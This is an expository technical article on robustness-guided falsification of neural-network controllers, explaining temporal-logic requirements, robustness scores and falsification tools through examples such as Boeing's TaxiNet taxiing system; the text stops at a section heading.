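# Robustness-guided falsification of learned controllers

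## The problem: finding conditions under which a trained controller breaks its requirement

Falsification is a method of testing automatic control systems in simulation. An engineer supplies a simulator, a set of conditions that may vary, and a precise requirement on the system's behaviour. A search program then runs simulations until it finds conditions under which the system breaks the requirement, or until its budget runs out. In robustness-guided falsification, the program scores each run by its robustness, a number that measures how close the run came to a violation, and uses that number to choose what to simulate next. Engineers developed the method for conventional control software, and researchers have since applied it to controllers that contain neural networks, which are hard to check by other means.

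### The closed loop

A controller, or policy, maps observations to actions. A learned controller is a trained neural network or depends on one. One example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed to steer an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead. A neural network uses each image to estimate the plane's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway, and a handwritten program turns the two estimates into a steering command. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) connected TaxiNet to the flight simulator X-Plane and searched for conditions under which the plane strays from the centreline.

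The steering command changes where the plane goes, which changes the next image. The controller and the physical system therefore form a closed loop, each acting on the other throughout the run. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. In *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe a plant model as differential, logical and algebraic equations for the plant's dynamics. For TaxiNet, X-Plane computes the aircraft's motion and renders the camera image, so the whole loop runs inside a computer.

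Developers often judge a network on recorded data instead. They hold back some of the recordings, compare the network's outputs with the right answers, and average the error. This test leaves out the effect that each output has on the next input when the network runs in the loop. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual account of this problem for imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert. The training data contain the states that the expert visited. A small error carries the robot into a state that the expert rarely or never visited, the network does worse there, and the errors compound.

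The growth can be fast. If each control step multiplies a deviation from the centreline by 1.1, a deviation of 1 cm passes 1 m after 49 steps, or about five seconds at ten steps a second. The compounding-error argument in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) uses such systems, where one entry of the linearised closed loop exceeds one in magnitude and multiplies an early mistake.

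*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares the prediction error of a varied set of trained networks on recorded data with how well they drove in a simulated city. The two correlated only weakly, and a network with very low prediction error could drive catastrophically badly. *LaWanle* (2026) cites evidence that the problem persists in newer models. In closed-loop tests on 28 kinds of traffic event, the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62 per cent of cases, against 81 per cent for a rule-based planner, and better scores on recorded data did not reliably carry over to driving. So a low average error on recorded images is weak evidence that a plane will stay on its centreline. The controller has to be tested in closed loop, with a failed run defined beforehand.

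### Writing the requirement down

Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the plane stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. In many tests, Fremont and colleagues let the plane start up to 8 m away, which breaks that requirement before the controller has done anything. They therefore weakened it to require that the plane come within 1.5 m of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

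To check thousands of runs automatically, a program needs this sentence written as a formula, here in temporal logic. Let $d$ be the plane's distance from the centreline in metres. The condition $d \le 1.5$ is true or false at each instant, and temporal operators turn it into a condition on the whole run.

"Always", written $\Box$, requires the condition at every moment from now on, so Boeing's original requirement is $\Box(d \le 1.5)$. "Eventually", written $\Diamond$, requires the condition at some moment, and a subscript sets the time window. $\Diamond_{[0,10]}(d \le 1.5)$ holds if the plane comes within 1.5 m of the centreline at least once in the first 10 seconds, even if it then moves away again. "Until", written $\mathcal{U}$, links two conditions. If $v$ is the plane's speed in metres per second, $(v < 5)\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,10]}\;(d \le 1.5)$ requires the plane to stay below 5 m/s until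 it is within 1.5 m of the centreline, and to get there within 10 seconds. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, take "until" as the basic operator and define "eventually $\varphi$" as "true until $\varphi$" and "always $\varphi$" as "not eventually not $\varphi$".

The weakened taxiing requirement nests two operators:

$$\varphi = \Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(d \le 1.5)$$

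The formula $\varphi$ requires the plane to be within 1.5 m of the centreline from some moment in the first 10 seconds onward. Swapping the operators to get $\Box\,\Diamond_{[0,10]}(d \le 1.5)$ would only require that, from every moment, the plane is within 1.5 m of the centreline at some point in the following 10 seconds. A plane that weaves from side to side across the runway could satisfy that. In a 30-second run, $\varphi$ is equivalent to $\Box_{[10,30]}(d \le 1.5)$, so the plane violates it only by being more than 1.5 m from the centreline at 10 seconds or later.

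The deadline also makes the requirement testable. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes safety properties (a certain bad event never happens) from liveness properties (a certain good event happens eventually). A single recorded run can refute a safety property, but no finite run can refute a liveness property such as "the plane eventually reaches the centreline", because the plane might still get there later. With a 10-second limit, a run refutes the requirement if the plane has not reached the centreline by then.

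Fremont and colleagues wrote their formulas in Metric Temporal Logic (MTL). Many other researchers use Signal Temporal Logic (STL), whose basic statements are inequalities on real-valued signals, such as the one on $d$ above. The choice makes little difference for the requirements discussed here.

### The falsification problem

Let $X$ be the search space, meaning everything the falsifier may vary, with ranges. Let $f$ be the simulator with the controller inside it, so that a point $x$ in $X$ produces a run $f(x)$. Given a specification $\varphi$, the task is to

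$$\text{find } x \in X \text{ such that } f(x) \text{ violates } \varphi.$$

A counterexample is a point at which the controller breaks its requirement. For TaxiNet, a point consists of six values: the plane's position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. Fremont and colleagues let the time range from 6 am to 6 pm and the heading deviate by up to 30 degrees. They chose the ranges so that a plane could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds. Otherwise, a search could return starting positions from which no controller would succeed, and failures there would not be evidence of a fault in TaxiNet.

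Some systems also receive an input that changes during the run, such as throttle position. A curve over time has infinitely many values, so the tester describes it by a few control points and the program interpolates between them. *S-TaLiRo*, by Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, gives the example of a heating system for ten rooms. The search could set ten starting temperatures, each between 17 and 18 degrees, and the four control points of one input signal, fourteen numbers in all. The requirement was that no room fall below its own minimum temperature, and the search found a run in which one did.

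The tester's choice of $X$ limits what any search can find. Snow is not among TaxiNet's six values, so no search of that space will expose a failure that only snow causes. The simulator can be a black box, because the falsifier only sets the conditions and observes the run. The falsifier needs no access to the network's weights or to the equations of motion, so the method suits large networks.

### Proof, random testing and altered pixels

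Formal verification instead tries to prove that no point in $X$ leads to a violation. It can succeed when a mathematical model of the system is available and small enough. Corso and colleagues note that analysts can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Falsification can handle larger systems but does not provide a proof. A single counterexample shows that the system, as simulated, breaks its requirement, but a thousand runs without one do not rule out a failure in the next. Corso and colleagues allow that confidence grows with further sampling. The 2026 survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, likewise places falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification.

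A counterexample also does not show how often the system will fail in use. Estimating that requires a probability distribution over the conditions and a method for estimating the total probability of those that cause failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the rest unexplored.

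Random testing addresses the same problem as guided falsification but ignores the results of earlier runs. If counterexamples fill a fraction $p$ of the search space, uniform random sampling needs $1/p$ simulations on average to find one. Often that takes little compute. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, tested a neural network that they had trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, varying the starting position and the pole's mass and length. It failed in 38 of 1,000 sampled configurations. At that rate, random sampling would find a first failure after about 26 simulations on average, so guidance would be unnecessary. If only one configuration in a million fails, random sampling needs a million simulations on average, and guidance becomes worthwhile.

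*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition among falsification tools, with uniform random sampling as a baseline and up to 1,500 simulations per search. One benchmark is a model of a car's automatic transmission. One of its requirements is that speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. When the throttle and brake could jump only every five seconds, random sampling found no violation of this requirement in ten searches. CRLFal, a tool that trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to provoke violations, found one in every search, after 31 simulations on average. Two other guided tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, found none. Another requirement for the same car is that the gearbox stay in third gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, and random sampling needed only one or two simulations to find a violation. A tool's success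 therefore means little without the random sampling result for the same task.

Falsification also differs from adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which an attacker alters an image's pixels until the classifier gives a wrong label. The falsifier for TaxiNet instead changes the clouds or the time of day, and the simulator renders the resulting image. Dreossi and colleagues call such quantities semantic features. The criterion for failure differs as well. A counterexample is a run in which the complete system breaks its requirement, whereas a network may misread one image without consequence because the control loop has time to recover. In one test by Dreossi and colleagues, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. The search found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Drivers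 may well encounter an orange vehicle, unlike a carefully computed pattern of pixels.

### From control engineering to neural networks

In 1977, the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to system design as a way to specify the order of events in a program. Later versions added clock time (MTL) and then inequalities on continuous signals (STL, in 2004), but the result for each run was still yes or no. Donzé and Maler objected that such a result doesn't distinguish a signal that slightly exceeds its limit from one that exceeds it enormously. It is also of little use in a search, since almost every run gives the same result.

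Between 2006 and 2009, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas developed a finer measure. Their robustness degree is positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and its magnitude grows with the run's distance from the boundary between the two. (In machine learning, "robustness" usually means a network's resistance to disturbed inputs instead.) In 2010, Donzé and Maler restated the measure for STL and added a second measure for timing. *Monte-carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* (Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2010) used robustness to steer random sampling towards violations.

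Software soon followed, with Donzé publishing the toolbox Breach in 2010 and Annapureddy and colleagues publishing S-TaLiRo in 2011. S-TaLiRo could falsify arbitrary models in Simulink, the program in which many engineers in the car and aircraft industries design their control software. At that time Breach could compute robustness but could not yet falsify such models. Both tools came out of work on conventional control systems, where engineers write the control law themselves.

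A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no specification to violate, because nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. VerifAI, the toolkit that Dreossi and colleagues released in 2019 for systems with learned parts, avoids this problem by putting the requirement on the whole control loop, for example that a car must keep its distance from cones, whatever the network outputs. Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI on TaxiNet a year later. By 2026 the competition that Khandait and colleagues describe included two neural controllers among its benchmarks, one for a levitating magnet and one for a steam condenser.

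Anyone deciding whether to trust such a controller will want to know what these searches find, and whether the failures would occur outside the simulator or only in conditions the system will never meet. If a search finds nothing, they will want to know how much of the search space it covered. If it finds failures, the obvious next step is to retrain the network on them, which may remove them or may only replace them with failures under other conditions.

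## Robustness: a number for how close a run came to a violation

A program computes the robustness of a run from the margin by which each basic condition holds or fails at each instant. It combines these margins, following the structure of the formula, into one signed value for the whole run.

### The rules

Let $\rho(\varphi, t)$ be the robustness of the formula $\varphi$ at time $t$ of a given run. For a basic condition it is simply the margin. The condition $d \le 1.5$ has robustness $1.5 - d(t)$, which is 0.1 when the plane is 1.4 m from the centreline and −0.5 when it is 2 m away. The other rules are:

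$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,\,t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\,t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\ \rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2,\,t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\ \rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t')\\
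\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\,t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t')} \rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

"Not" ($\neg$) changes the sign. "And" ($\wedge$) takes the smaller value, because a run violates a conjunction if it violates either part. "Or" ($\vee$) takes the larger. "Always" is a conjunction over every time in its window, so it takes the lowest value there, while "eventually" takes the highest. The robustness of the run is the whole formula's value at time 0.

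An example of an "until" requirement is that the plane stay below 5 m/s until it is within 1.5 m of the centreline, and get there within 10 seconds. Suppose that at 0, 5 and 10 seconds the plane is 6, 3 and 1.2 m from the line and moving at 3, 4.8 and 4.5 m/s. Each instant is a possible moment of arrival, and its score is the smaller of the distance margin at that instant and the lowest speed margin before it. The first two instants score −4.5 and −1.5 because the plane is still too far from the line. At 10 seconds the distance margin is 0.3 and the lowest earlier speed margin is 0.2, so the score is 0.2. The robustness is the highest of the three scores, 0.2.

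### The taxiing requirement by hand

The weakened TaxiNet requirement was $\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(d \le 1.5)$, which means that the plane must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline from some moment in the first 10 seconds onward. Here is an invented 30-second run, sampled every five seconds.

| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset $d$ (m) | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
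| Margin $1.5 - d$ | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lowest margin from here to the end | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the robustness of the inner formula, $\Box(d \le 1.5)$, at each instant. The "eventually" operator takes the highest of the row's first three entries (0, 5 and 10 seconds), which is 0.3. The run satisfies the requirement with 0.3 m to spare.

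If the plane instead swerves, so that its offset at 25 seconds is 2.1 m rather than 0.7 m, the margin there becomes −0.6, which is also the lowest margin from 10 seconds onward. The entries for 0 and 5 seconds stay at −4.5 and −1.5. The highest of the three entries is −0.6, so the run is a violation.

### What the sign and the size guarantee

A positive value means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means the run violates it. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) proves this for every MTL formula. The rules make the result plausible, since a minimum is positive only if all its members are, and a maximum is positive if any of them is. This property is essential for falsification because a negative value always marks a real counterexample in the simulator, even if the robustness value is a poor guide for the search.

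A robustness of zero does not determine whether a run satisfied its requirement. At exactly 1.5 m from the centreline, $d \le 1.5$ holds and $d < 1.5$ fails, yet both have a robustness of zero. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied, but that convention cannot be right for every formula, because the negation of $d \le 1.5$ also has a robustness of zero at that point, and a condition and its negation cannot both hold. Falsifiers avoid this problem by counting only values below zero as violations.

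Fainekos and Pappas proved that the absolute value of a run's robustness is the radius of a tube around the run in which the verdict does not change. If a run has robustness 0.3, every run that stays within 0.3 of it at every instant also satisfies the formula. If a run has robustness −0.6, every run that stays within 0.6 of it at every instant also violates the formula.

It need not be the largest such tube. Fainekos and Pappas use "robustness degree" for the exact distance from a run to the nearest run with the opposite verdict. Computing it would require a description of all the signals that satisfy the formula, so they used the recursive rules instead, whose result can be smaller in size than the exact distance but never larger. In one of their examples, a signal stays at 0 and must at every moment lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by 2 in either direction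 before violating this requirement, but the rules give 1 because each half of the "or" has a margin of 1. If the requirement is instead that the signal be at least 0 or at most 0 at every moment, no signal can violate it, yet the rules give 0 for a signal that stays at 0.

They proved that the two values agree for a satisfied formula that contains only basic conditions, "and" and "always". In a 30-second run, the taxiing formula reduces to $\Box_{[10,30]}(d \le 1.5)$, so the result of 0.3 is exact.

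All this assumes that the recorded samples represent the run. In the five seconds between samples in the table, the plane could leave the 1.5 m band and return. Fainekos and Pappas gave conditions under which a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous signal. Roughly, the signal must not be able to move further between samples than the robustness computed from them. Simulators usually record far more often. The benchmarks that Khandait and colleagues describe use a step of 0.01 seconds, in which a plane drifting sideways at 2 m/s moves 2 cm.

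For STL, Donzé and Maler take the margin from the inequality as the engineer wrote it, whereas Fainekos and Pappas measure the distance to the set of acceptable values. Writing $2d \le 3$ instead of $d \le 1.5$ leaves the requirement and Fainekos and Pappas's value unchanged, but doubles Donzé and Maler's value. Donzé and Maler accordingly prove that the verdict holds as long as the quantities in the inequalities change by less than the robustness.

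Donzé and Maler also pointed out that a margin in metres doesn't capture timing. Two planes whose greatest distance from the line after the 10-second deadline is 1.2 m both have robustness 0.3, even if one came inside the 1.5 m band at 4 seconds and the other at 9.5. But a one-second delay would make the second plane fail. They therefore defined time robustness, the amount by which events in the run can shift earlier or later without changing the verdict, and proved the matching guarantee for it. They then combined the two measures to give the margin in time for any chosen margin in space. The falsifiers in this section use the space version.

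### Conditions in different units

A guided search moves towards points with lower robustness. This works when a lower value means the search has come closer to a violation, which is often not the case.

The automatic-transmission benchmark in the yearly competition has separate limits of 120 on the car's speed $v$ and 4,750 revolutions per minute on the engine speed $\omega$. Suppose an engineer joins them in one requirement, $\Box(v < 120 \wedge \omega < 4750)$, and that at the worst instant of a run the car's speed is 100 and the engine speed is 4,250. The margins are 20 and 500, so the robustness is the smaller margin, 20. The engine speed is proportionally closer to its limit, with 11 per cent left against 17 per cent for the car's speed. But if the car's speed stays at 100, the engine speed doesn't affect the robustness until it passes 4,730, so an input that raised it to 4,700 would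 still score 20.

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls this the scale problem. When one quantity takes large values and another takes small ones, either can hide the other's contribution. The result depends on the units chosen, and in revolutions per hour the engine's margin would be 30,000. With "or", the larger margin hides the smaller one, because the value is the maximum of the two. Many industrial requirements contain an "or", since they have the form "whenever A happens, B must hold", which is logically "not A, or B". One of the paper's examples requires the car to go faster than 20 whenever the engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute. At 3,000 revolutions per minute and a speed of 25, the value at that instant is the larger of 1,000 and 5, so the car's speed does not affect it.

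This can make a search fail. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, tested the same transmission with CMA-ES, an optimiser that repeatedly samples candidate inputs and shifts its sampling towards the better ones. The requirement was that whenever the engine reaches 4,770 revolutions per minute, it stay above 1,000 for the next second. Of 50 searches, 12 found a violation within 2,500 simulations. Ernst and Fejlek then joined a second requirement, about the car's speed, to the first with "and". Every input that broke the first requirement also broke the combination, so the task was no harder in principle, but none of the 50 searches found a violation.

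For "and", the simple solution is to test the parts separately, because a run breaks "always A and B" exactly when it breaks "always A" or "always B". Zhang and colleagues automated the choice of part. Their program tries some simulations on each part, measures how far the search lowers that part's robustness relative to its earlier values, and gives more simulations to the part whose robustness falls further by this measure. Changing the units had almost no effect on the results, and the program also did better than Breach on existing benchmarks where the problem is slight. However, it handles only two parts under a single "always". An "or" also needs more care than an "and", because both parts must fail at the same instant.

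Dividing every signal by its typical size, the obvious fix for mismatched scales, can make falsification less effective. In one test, the requirement was that vehicle speed stay below 135 and engine speed below 4,780. Breach did worst when vehicle speed was multiplied by 100, which put both signals in the thousands, and best when vehicle speed was scaled down. Scaling it down makes the minimum of the two margins follow vehicle speed alone, which was presumably the better guide for that requirement. An engineer can't easily know beforehand which signal will be the better guide.

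The falsification tool ForeSee therefore uses a different measure, QB-robustness ("quantitative and Boolean"), which computes a margin for one chosen part of the formula and only a yes or no for the rest. If the chosen part is A, the robustness of "A or B" is infinite wherever B holds and equals A's margin wherever B fails. In the example with the 4,000-revolution threshold, choosing the car's speed gives the lowest value of speed minus 20 over the instants when the engine is above the threshold, so the tool never compares revolutions with kilometres per hour. The sign is correct whichever part the tool chooses, but some choices guide the search far better than others. ForeSee learns which choices work better through a tree search over the structure of the formula, favouring branches where the robustness has fallen most.

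ForeSee's developers compared it with Breach on 30 requirements, running 30 searches of up to 15 minutes for each. ForeSee had the higher falsification rate on 25 of them. On several, Breach succeeded in at most two searches while ForeSee succeeded in at least 29. Rescaling a signal could take Breach from succeeding almost every time to never succeeding, but it barely changed ForeSee's rate. Since both tools used CMA-ES underneath, the comparison is good evidence that the robustness measure caused the difference. ForeSee did clearly worse on one requirement, which joined several parts with "or", so every part had to be violated, and each was hard to violate. No single part guided the search well, so the time ForeSee spent looking for one was wasted.

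### One instant decides the value

The rule for "always" keeps only the lowest margin. In the taxiing run, the offset at 10 seconds set the value at 0.3. The plane's offset at 25 seconds could have grown from 0.7 to 1.2 m without changing that value. If a search had been gradually producing a late swerve, the value would not have reflected its progress until the swerve became the worst moment of the run.

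*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) calls the instant that determines the robustness the critical time, and illustrates it with the requirement that a car stay at or below 120 for 20 seconds. With full throttle at the first three of seven control points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 at 20 seconds, so its robustness is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, so its robustness is about −0.2. Both robustness values come from the speed at 20 seconds. In the first run, the car passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. Even full throttle barely breaks the limit, so counterexamples occupy a small part of the search space, which may be why random sampling failed on a version of this task in the competition.

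One remedy is to let every instant contribute. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to choose the inputs during the run and rewarded it at each step with

$$r = e^{-\rho} - 1,$$

where $\rho$ is the robustness at that step of the condition inside the "always". The training maximises the sum of the rewards. Low margins dominate the sum, but the others still count. For the five taxiing margins from 10 seconds onward it is −1.98. If the offset at 25 seconds grows from 0.7 to 1.1 m, it rises to −1.76, although the minimum stays at 0.3.

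The sum lacks the sign guarantee. With the 2.1 m swerve it is −0.61, still negative like that of the safe run, even though the plane has broken its requirement. Akazaki and colleagues therefore check the formula itself at the end of each run and use the sum only as guidance. Their results on the transmission were good but varied by requirement. For a plain speed limit, one of their two learning algorithms found a violation in all 20 searches and the other in 13, each within 200 simulations. Two conventional optimisers, simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, found none. On a requirement about gear changes, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 85 per cent of searches and their algorithms in 75 and 10 per cent. The experiment changed the reward and the search method together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward.

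A related idea is to score each step by how much it contributes to a violation. The lowest margin so far in a run can only fall or stay level, so after one bad moment, milder ones leave it unchanged. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) proposes monitors that instead track whether the current behaviour is a cause of the verdict, and proves how their output relates to that of ordinary robustness monitors. The falsifier CRLFal uses the output of such a monitor as its reward. As Khandait and colleagues describe it, the tool's network chooses an input, the simulator extends the run a little, and the monitor computes how much the latest behaviour contributed to breaking the requirement. CRLFal's success on the 120 speed limit is consistent with this idea, but here too the search method differed as well as the reward. *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time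 Specifications...* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies causation to the opposite task of training a controller to meet its requirement.

Smooth approximations go after the minimum directly. As a function of the margins, a minimum has kinks where the lowest value passes from one instant or condition to another, and at a kink the gradient is undefined. A common substitute for the minimum of margins $m_1, \dots, m_n$ is

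$$-\frac{1}{k}\,\ln\!\big(e^{-k m_1} + \dots + e^{-k m_n}\big),$$

which has a gradient everywhere and approaches the true minimum as $k$ grows. For the five taxiing margins and $k = 10$ it gives 0.26 instead of 0.3. With five margins the error can reach 0.16, so a slightly negative result could come from a run that satisfies the requirement. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list several measures of this kind, including averages over time, and note that they suit gradient-based optimisation and the design of controllers.

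Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, follow the safe procedure of searching with an approximation of the specification, then running the resulting input on the real simulator and computing the exact robustness there. Smoothing does not solve the scale problem, and Zhang and colleagues note that even replacing "or" and "and" with sums and products does not solve it.

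### Flat regions and jumps

For some requirements, robustness gives a search almost no guidance, because small changes to the input rarely change its value. One of Ernst and Fejlek's examples forbids a particular sequence: the car exceeds 50 in the first 10 seconds, is in first gear at some point in the next 10, and is in fourth gear at some point in the 10 after that. Suppose a run reaches a speed of 70 in the first window, never drops below third gear in the second and reaches fourth in the third. Its robustness is 1, determined by the missing first gear. Slightly more or less throttle doesn't change the gears, so the robustness stays at 1. CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately on this requirement, because all the neighbouring points had the same robustness.

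When an input makes the gearbox drop to second gear, the value jumps to 0, and with first gear it jumps to −1. These jumps come from the simulated system, where a slightly harder press on the brake can trigger a gear change. Smoothing the formula will not remove them, because the minimum and maximum rules already turn small changes in the margins into only small changes in the result.

The ATheNA tool lets an engineer supply the missing slope. Its score is a weighted average of the robustness and a fitness function that the engineer writes by hand for each system. For the 120 speed limit in the 2026 competition, the robustness had a weight of 0.4, and a function that favours high throttle in the first 17 seconds and little braking in the first 25 had a weight of 0.6. For the requirement that the gearbox hold first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, the robustness had no weight.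 The search steered the first three throttle settings towards 35, 0 and 50 per cent and the brake towards its maximum. According to Khandait and colleagues, the ATheNA team designed these functions by reverse-engineering the models.

So the method depends on someone who already has a good idea of where the fault lies. That is reasonable for a gearbox, but an engineer may have no such idea for a neural network that reads camera images. The extra term also doesn't guarantee success, since ATheNA was one of the guided tools that missed the violation of the 120 speed limit.

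Ernst and Fejlek search for violations without using robustness. Their program picks a random target among the possible outputs, finds the earlier run that came closest to it, and simulates a slightly altered version of that run's input. Repeating this spreads the runs over many kinds of behaviour, including rare ones, and the program checks each run for a violation. They found it competitive with other falsifiers and able to solve some problems that the others could not, and they suggest using its runs as starting points for a robustness-guided search. The two approaches complement each other, because ignoring robustness wastes simulations when it is informative.

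### Three things robustness does not measure

Robustness describes a single run, so it does not measure the probability of failure across many runs. Donzé and Maler make the same distinction between a set of behaviours, to which a probability applies, and a single behaviour, which either satisfies the formula or does not. For example, a robustness of 0.3 m at noon under a clear sky does not indicate how often the plane will leave its band over a year of mixed weather.

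It also doesn't show that the plane would be safe a minute later or under slightly thicker cloud. The tube that Fainekos and Pappas proved safe surrounds the plane's path, and a small change in conditions can move the path by more than 0.3 m. They do point out that if small changes in the starting conditions move the run by at most $\delta$, and the robustness is greater than $\delta$, then all the runs from those conditions are safe. But this requires a proven bound on how strongly the whole loop reacts to a change, which is hard to obtain when the loop contains a large neural network.

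A more negative value does not mean a worse accident either. The taxiing plane scores −0.6 whether it reaches 2.1 m for a moment or stays there for 20 seconds. If the requirement is that a car keep at least half a metre from traffic cones, a car that brushes a cone at walking pace and one that hits it at motorway speed both score −0.5, because speed does not appear in the formula. An engineer who wants a search to find the most harmful failures has to include a measure of harm in the requirement.

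Robustness here also differs from robustness in machine learning, which means a network's resistance to disturbed inputs. A network can be robust in that sense and still steer badly. If its estimate of the plane's position is off by the same two metres for every similar late-afternoon image, its output is stable, but the run has negative robustness. A network whose estimates swing from one frame to the next can still produce runs with positive robustness, because the plane responds slowly and averages out the errors.

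## How S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI search

S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI run the same basic loop of simulating, scoring and choosing the next point. They differ mainly in how the user describes the search space and in the optimiser, the algorithm that chooses the next point.

### The loop

Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *PSY-TaLiRo*, describe the loop for the Python successor of S-TaLiRo. The other tools follow nearly the same steps:

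1. The optimiser proposes a list of numbers, each within a range that the user has set.
2. The tool splits the list into quantities that stay fixed during the run, such as a starting position, and control-point values, from which it builds the input signals.
3. The simulator runs the controller and the plant under those conditions and returns the outputs with their times.
4. A monitor computes the robustness of the run.
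5. If the robustness is negative, the search stops and returns the counterexample. Otherwise the optimiser receives the value and proposes another list, until the budget runs out.

The optimiser treats steps 2 to 4 as a single function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number, so the same optimiser works whether the function contains a gearbox model or a neural network.

When its budget runs out, S-TaLiRo returns the run with the lowest robustness it found. Annapureddy and colleagues suggest that a developer examine this run to learn why the requirement holds, or where to search next. PSY-TaLiRo can also continue past the first violation and use its whole budget to look for lower robustness.

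The loop assumes that the same list always produces the same run. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) state this as a condition on the systems they test in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. A driving simulator with random traffic violates this condition unless the tester fixes the random seed. Otherwise, a counterexample may not recur on replay.

### From a curve to a list of numbers

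Control points represent an input signal as a short list of numbers. Without them, the optimiser would have to choose a throttle value at every simulation step, or 3,000 values for a 30-second signal with a 0.01-second step. Abbas and colleagues call this infeasible for long simulations. The tool also needs a rule for filling in the values between control points.

Suppose the control points lie at 0, 10, 20 and 30 seconds and the optimiser proposes throttle values of 20, 80, 0 and 50 per cent. A piecewise-constant rule holds the throttle at 20 for ten seconds, then jumps to 80. A piecewise-linear rule moves steadily from one value to the next. Between control points at times $\tau_{i-1}$ and $\tau_i$ with values $\lambda_{i-1}$ and $\lambda_i$, the linear signal is

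$$u(t) = (1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{i-1} + \alpha\,\lambda_i, \qquad \alpha = \frac{t-\tau_{i-1}}{\tau_i-\tau_{i-1}},$$

which gives a throttle of 50 at 5 seconds. A spline passes through the same values along a smooth curve.

Each rule excludes most of the possible signals. If the throttle can change only every five seconds, no search will try a one-second press of the pedal, or any oscillation with a period shorter than ten seconds. The choice can even make a requirement impossible to violate. One benchmark in the yearly falsification competition is a controller for an engine's air-fuel mixture. One of its requirements limits the error in the mixture after a sudden throttle movement, defined as a change from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or the reverse, within 0.05 seconds. The throttle ranges from 0 to 61.2 degrees, so with linear interpolation between points five seconds apart, it can move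 at most about 0.6 degrees in 0.05 seconds. The condition is never met, and every run passes. With a piecewise-constant signal, the throttle can jump far enough to meet the condition, so a violation becomes possible.

More control points allow more signals but make the search harder. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, point out that engineers need good insight into the system to choose how many to use. Their tool, SITAR, starts from a coarse grid of times and values and refines it when the search finds nothing. It also keeps a list of inputs it has tried, so that it doesn't simulate them again.

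Tool developers define input signals quite differently for the same system. For a model of a car's automatic transmission, the S-TaLiRo team used seven throttle points and three brake points at even intervals for most requirements (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, 2019). The Breach team used three throttle points and two brake points, and also let the search change their timing. Two tools can therefore get different results because they were able to build different signals. For this reason the competition also has a second track, in which every tool must use the same signal format.

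### S-TaLiRo: a random walk towards low robustness

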